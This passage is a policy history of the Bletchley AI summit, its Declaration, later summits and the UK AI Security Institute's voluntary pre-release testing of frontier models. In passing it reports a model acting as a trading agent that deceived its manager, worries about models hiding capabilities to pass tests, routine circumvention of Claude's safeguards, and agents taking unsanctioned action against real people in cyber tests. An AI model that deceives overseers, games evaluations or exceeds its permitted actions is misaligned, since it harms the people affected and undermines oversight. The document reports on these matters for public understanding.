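The remaining dispute was between what Clifford crudely called "AI takers and AI makers". All the companies able to train the largest models were in the United States, London or China, and delegates asked what that meant for the global south. The Declaration supports "bridging the digital divide" and helping developing countries build their own capacity, but it does not promise them money, computing power or access to models.

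### Whether the Taskforce shaped the text

The demonstrations came too late to shape the Declaration. Officials aimed to settle its wording by 25 October, a week before delegates saw the demonstrations. The UK government's summit website (*Policy Updates*, 2023) dates the Declaration to the first day of the summit. The government's press release announcing the agreement that day (UK government, 2023) described the talks at Bletchley as still under way.

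The draft could have changed late, but the known changes don't seem to reflect the Taskforce's influence. In Apollo's test, a model acting as a trading agent deceived its manager, and a draft influenced by that result would probably have kept the stronger language on control.

The Taskforce had more opportunity to influence the declaration in September and October, when Clifford was both negotiating and serving on its advisory board. The passage closest to its work, on evaluation metrics, testing tools and public sector capability, was already in the October draft. The Taskforce was Britain's own example of public sector capability, so the negotiators may well have had it in mind.

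The government made research on evaluating models a summit objective on 4 September, three days before the Taskforce published its first progress report. Ministers may have taken the idea from the Taskforce, or they may have set up the Taskforce because they already had it. Clifford did not credit the Taskforce with any of the wording when he discussed the Declaration with MPs.

There is better evidence that the Taskforce affected who would lead the summit's scientific report. Mian told the committee that the Taskforce's advisory board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio".

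### The State of the Science report

On 2 November, the countries agreed to support an expert review of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the review would summarise existing research and identify priorities for further research, without recommending policies. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. In October, Britain had proposed an annual report, but the statement provided for only one, before the next summit.

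Britain asked Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, to chair the report. Speed mattered as well as reputation. Aaron Bell worried that a report needing the agreement of 28 countries would be out of date by the time it was published. Clifford replied that Bengio had seen the urgency and felt able to finish it in six months, while UN processes tended to take much longer.

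Bengio had warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so he was not neutral. The rule against policy recommendations and the panel of experts nominated by governments probably limited how much his views shaped the report.

The AI Security Institute came to provide the report's secretariat. Clifford had told MPs that a small team would "physically type the report" while the panel supplied the expertise. For the 2026 edition, nine of the Institute's staff shared the work with five people from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes the Institute's role as operational support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the report that the writers had full discretion over its content.

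An interim version came out in May 2024, shortly before the next summit (DevelopmentAid, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*). The first full edition followed in January 2025 under a new name, the International AI Safety Report. It drew on 100 experts and covered copyright, environmental damage, biological attacks and the manipulation of public opinion, according to Ali (2025), *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*.

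In the second edition (February 2026), Bengio and his co-authors concentrated on risks at the frontier and left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly because a new UN scientific panel would cover wider concerns. This narrower scope was closer to the report's original commission. It also resolved the Bletchley dispute over how broadly to define "safety" in favour of the narrow view, at least for this report.

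The United States declined to back the second edition, although Bengio confirmed that its government had commented on earlier drafts. Every other country on the Declaration's original list, including China, is listed as having nominated experts to the advisory panel. It is unclear whether the US government objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements, as it had just done with the World Health Organization.

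The practical loss was small, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the report. But the first task the Declaration set was to build a shared understanding of the risks among governments, and the country with the most leading developers no longer endorsed the report, which was the main attempt to do this.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next two summits on the basis that they would be about AI safety. Neither host kept "safety" in its summit's title. Britain had wanted a summit every six months, but the gaps between them grew from six months to nine and then twelve.

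The Seoul summit of May 2024 stayed closest to Bletchley. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration that built on the earlier one, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A larger group of ministers then went further than Bletchley by agreeing to work on thresholds for severe risks, including the risk that a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

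China took part in the talks at the AI Seoul Summit but did not sign the ministers' statement, The Independent reported. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names 27 countries and the EU. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list, so absence did not necessarily mean disagreement with the content.

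The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. The declaration called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. Vice President Vance told the summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reported. Britain gave little explanation at the time. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling the summit a "missed opportunity".

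The United States rejoined the signatories for the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which China also endorsed. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, about three times the Bletchley total, and reports that the text contains no concrete commitments. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit. The official outcome did not cover loss of control or national security, but Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed both in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever".

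### The charge that it was symbolic

Some commentators thought from the start that the Declaration mattered less than what came with it. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, contrasted its "warm words" with more concrete results such as the AI Safety Institute and the scientific report. Schneider told Clifford that Bletchley had been the easy case, because it is easy to get governments to agree that a new technology is important, and that the difficulty would come when someone proposed limits.

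Clifford defended Bletchley as the first international meeting to put AI safety at its centre. He told MPs that, in the summer of 2023, the organisers would probably have been happy with that as the main outcome. Martin agreed that the text was thin on detail but thought it mattered that a community of officials now existed and would meet again. He pointed out that governments had held no such conversation in the early days of the internet, and that people now live with the cyberattacks that followed.

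Events at the later summits mostly support the critics. Even if the Declaration put safety on the summits' agenda, it did not keep it there for long. Schneider's prediction came true within six months, when ministers moved on to thresholds and China did not sign. The United States and China did not agree on a summit text again until New Delhi, and that text was also very general. Four summits make only a loose pattern, and the change of American president in 2025 explains part of it, but the pattern suggests that the Bletchley text won wide support because it required little of its signatories.

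The Declaration is easier to defend on what has happened outside the summits. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which presented its first report in July 2026 at a meeting open to all 193 member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among policy experts later that month. Participants thought international bodies were converging on a common set of risks, and partly credited the UN report and the International AI Safety Report. Developers have also done some of what the Declaration asked. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025.

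Bletchley's contribution to this is uncertain, because models improved so quickly that governments and companies would probably have had to address the risks anyway. Governments also still have other priorities. In the consultation before the UN meeting, they alone ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

Clifford had hoped that a written agreement would help China and the West stay in contact later, when they found it harder to talk. China has since focused on its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

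## How the Taskforce's work led to government testing of AI models

Government testing of AI models began with a promise of "early or priority access" from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak secured the promise at the Downing Street meeting in May 2023 and announced it in June, before Hogarth took over the Taskforce. TIME reports that the government had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, so a small team in Downing Street then had to work out what the companies had offered.

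### What the June promise meant

The most generous reading was that Britain would receive the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Researchers who have the weights can study how a model works inside instead of only reading its answers. The companies might also have transferred models to secure government computers, where officials could test them on classified subjects such as nuclear weapons. Or "access" might just have meant a link to a model on a company's own computers, where its staff could watch the tests. The timing was also vague, because "early or priority" access, taken literally, would allow a company to offer a model that was already on sale.

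The government's request for the models' weights strained its relations with the companies. The weights were the companies' most valuable property, which they had spent millions of dollars protecting from theft. The companies also feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would ask for the same. Officials then realised they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and, according to TIME, privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They thought keeping the companies cooperative was more important than winning the argument.

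Clifford gave MPs a more principled reason, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said governments needed to test a model in the form the public would get it. Officials should test the chatbot if customers would use the model that way, and should also test fine-tuning (further training on customers' own data) if customers could do it. Only a model that anyone could download would need testing in full.

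This rule works well for misuse by ordinary customers, but less well for a stolen model, since the thief would have the weights, or for a model that hides what it can do. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that with the Institute's current level of access, some experiments were possible only inside the companies. He said the Institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

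Because the tests ran on the companies' computers, some researchers worried that a company could watch them and adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. They could, for example, ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Irving argued that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

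Clifford also told MPs about this "logging-free access", but said its purpose was to keep the government's inputs out of future versions of a model. Both purposes are plausible. It is not clear how the government could check that the companies kept no logs.

The contracts took a long time because of the commercial and security interests involved. On 8 November, Clifford said that Britain was still negotiating them with the three companies. Sunak had therefore announced a wider testing agreement at Bletchley before the contracts for the first one were complete.

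### The agreement of 2 November

The wider agreement came out of the session Sunak chaired on the summit's second day. The official text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The session was for allies only, so China was not included.

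The official text lists ten names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google owns Google DeepMind, so the best count is nine companies, the number Clifford gave MPs, though some accounts say eight. Seven of the companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French company that favoured open release, and Elon Musk's xAI.

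Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that companies should not do all the testing themselves, because they lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats and were under growing commercial pressure. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and Clifford doubted that it would wait so long again.

Models were to be tested for "critical national security, safety and societal risks" before and after release. Clifford described the tests more narrowly, as covering the most extreme risks.

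The text is weaker than the announcement suggested and does not mention access to models. In it, the participants "recognised the importance of" governments and developers working together on testing. The UK government used firmer wording in its chair's summary the same day, which records that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Clifford acknowledged to MPs that the agreement was non-binding and that in theory the parties could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", but he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

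In a passage that became more important later, governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Eight of the nine companies were American, so the United States had the strongest claim under this wording to lead the testing. Britain could expect other governments to share results for models used in Britain, but only where they thought it safe and appropriate.

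Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that Sunak had not explained how the summit agreement differed from the June promise, "if at all". The new agreement included nine companies instead of three, involved other governments, and was explicitly about testing before release, but it did little to clarify what a company had to hand over.

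### From Taskforce to Institute

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies, researchers and the public. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

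The same paper stated that the Institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Some of this caution had a scientific basis, since a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model has none. The limits also meant that a company could still release a model after the Institute had told it about problems.

Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding at the same level until the end of the decade. The £100 million was probably the sum announced for the Taskforce in April. It was around ten times the budget of the American equivalent, according to TIME.

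Some British officials had reportedly hoped that the Taskforce would become a testing hub for other countries. That became less likely on the first day of the summit, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. The institute would write guidelines for evaluating risks and advise regulators on matters such as labelling AI-generated material. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an order that legally required companies to tell the federal government when they were training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results. Britain had only a promise from companies. President Trump later revoked the American order.

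James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, played down the rivalry, telling Perrigo, "This isn't about hoarding, this is about sharing." But at the committee hearing, Greg Clark argued that Britain was falling behind because the American institute would guide regulators. Mian replied that it was too early to say whether the British institute would do so.

The two institutes tested some models jointly. In August 2024 the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release, which made Britain's position less special. TIME wrote in January 2025 that the Americans might be better placed than the British to secure exclusive access.

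### Whether the companies kept the agreement

The leading companies let the Institute test models before release. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. TIME named those three as Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By late 2025 the Institute had tested more than 30 systems, according to its Frontier AI Trends Report, although that total does not show how many were tested before release.

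The three named models all came from the companies that had promised access in June 2023. What Britain gained from the six companies that joined in November is much less clear. They may have cooperated without publicity, or the Institute may have concentrated on the companies with the strongest models. On this evidence, the summit added less to pre-release testing than the number of companies on the list suggests.

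The Institute continued to work with Anthropic in 2026. It evaluated Claude Mythos in April, which made other governments keen to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the Institute was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

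This arrangement broke down in September. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A second case followed on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the Institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

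The Institute got its access back after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). By then the models released on 22 September were already in public use, so the Institute seems to have missed the chance to test them before release.

The agreement has therefore held much of the time, but not reliably. More than two years of cooperation from the leading companies is a fairly good record for a promise with no legal force. Clifford had warned that a party could walk away, and in the end the pressure came from a government that had taken part in the 2023 session. The United States could argue that it was following the text, which gave each government a role in testing models developed in its own country. But Britain had presented the agreement to the public as a promise of testing before release, and the agreement failed by that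 standard in September 2026.

### The Institute in late 2026

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament describes partnerships with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community, and a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to parliamentarians that the new name did not mean dropping research on loss of control, because risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

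Social harms seem to have become less of a priority. The 2023 founding paper listed bias, privacy and effects on democracy among the Institute's early priorities. A government answer of October 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), mentions cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The list may not be complete, but it is closer to the summit's original agenda than to the broader one Clifford defended to MPs.

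The Institute's place in government is a little confusing. Its website still described it as part of DSIT at the end of November 2026, but the committee of MPs that now scrutinises its work oversees a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office released *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and a department covering digital policy and culture.

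The Institute can reach the Prime Minister, but it still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its directors wrote to him directly in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), a Danish newspaper report on the letter, describes a new advance that has sped up AI development and a risk that the people behind it will lose control.

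### The case against voluntary testing

The UK government recorded in its chair's summary of the Bletchley summit that several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers should have to prove some models safe before releasing them, or that governments should test models while companies were still training them. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful developers. More than two years later, Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

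The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, calls the Institute's work "invaluable" but concludes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that companies will give early access to models, report incidents, or act when the Institute's assessment differs from their own. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's safety rules, including the lack of powers to demand access and to halt a release.

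Ministers have defended the voluntary system without committing to keep it. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to rule out a law on testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The government usually argues that existing regulators should deal with most AI where people use it. According to Westminster Brief, a minister who was asked about voluntary commitments pointed to existing regulation, new powers over illegal chatbot content and the Institute's international standing. None of these obliges a developer to let the Institute test a model. The government's argument is also hard to apply to frontier risks, because a regulator who acts only once a model is in use may be too late. Mian made much the same distinction in 2023, when he told MPs that frontier safety was the one area where government could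 assess the risks before deployment.

Another complaint is that the results are kept secret. TIME reports that the Institute often doesn't publish its findings or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Security is a strong reason to withhold details of weapons tests, since they could show an attacker which model to use and how. It is a much weaker reason for not saying whether a company fixed a problem, because the Institute could often do that without describing the problem. Irving gave a more practical explanation for the Institute's general caution, saying that a body that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies.

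The Institute publishes some unwelcome results. Its joint tests with the Americans found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Claude. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in the Institute's cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The Institute has been less responsive to Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the Institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

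Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. This is good evidence that the testing is useful, but outsiders cannot tell how many the companies fixed or whether any finding has delayed a release.

A law requiring companies to give access, report incidents and respond to findings would help with some of this. It might not have prevented the dispute of September 2026, because the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and the American one has far more power over them. Britain's main leverage would be to keep a model off its market, which would also deprive British users of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the Institute should depend less on early access and put more effort into supporting independent testing firms and research on topics such as verifying what AI agents do. The committee wants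 the law changed, and has also begun collecting evidence on an international convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027.
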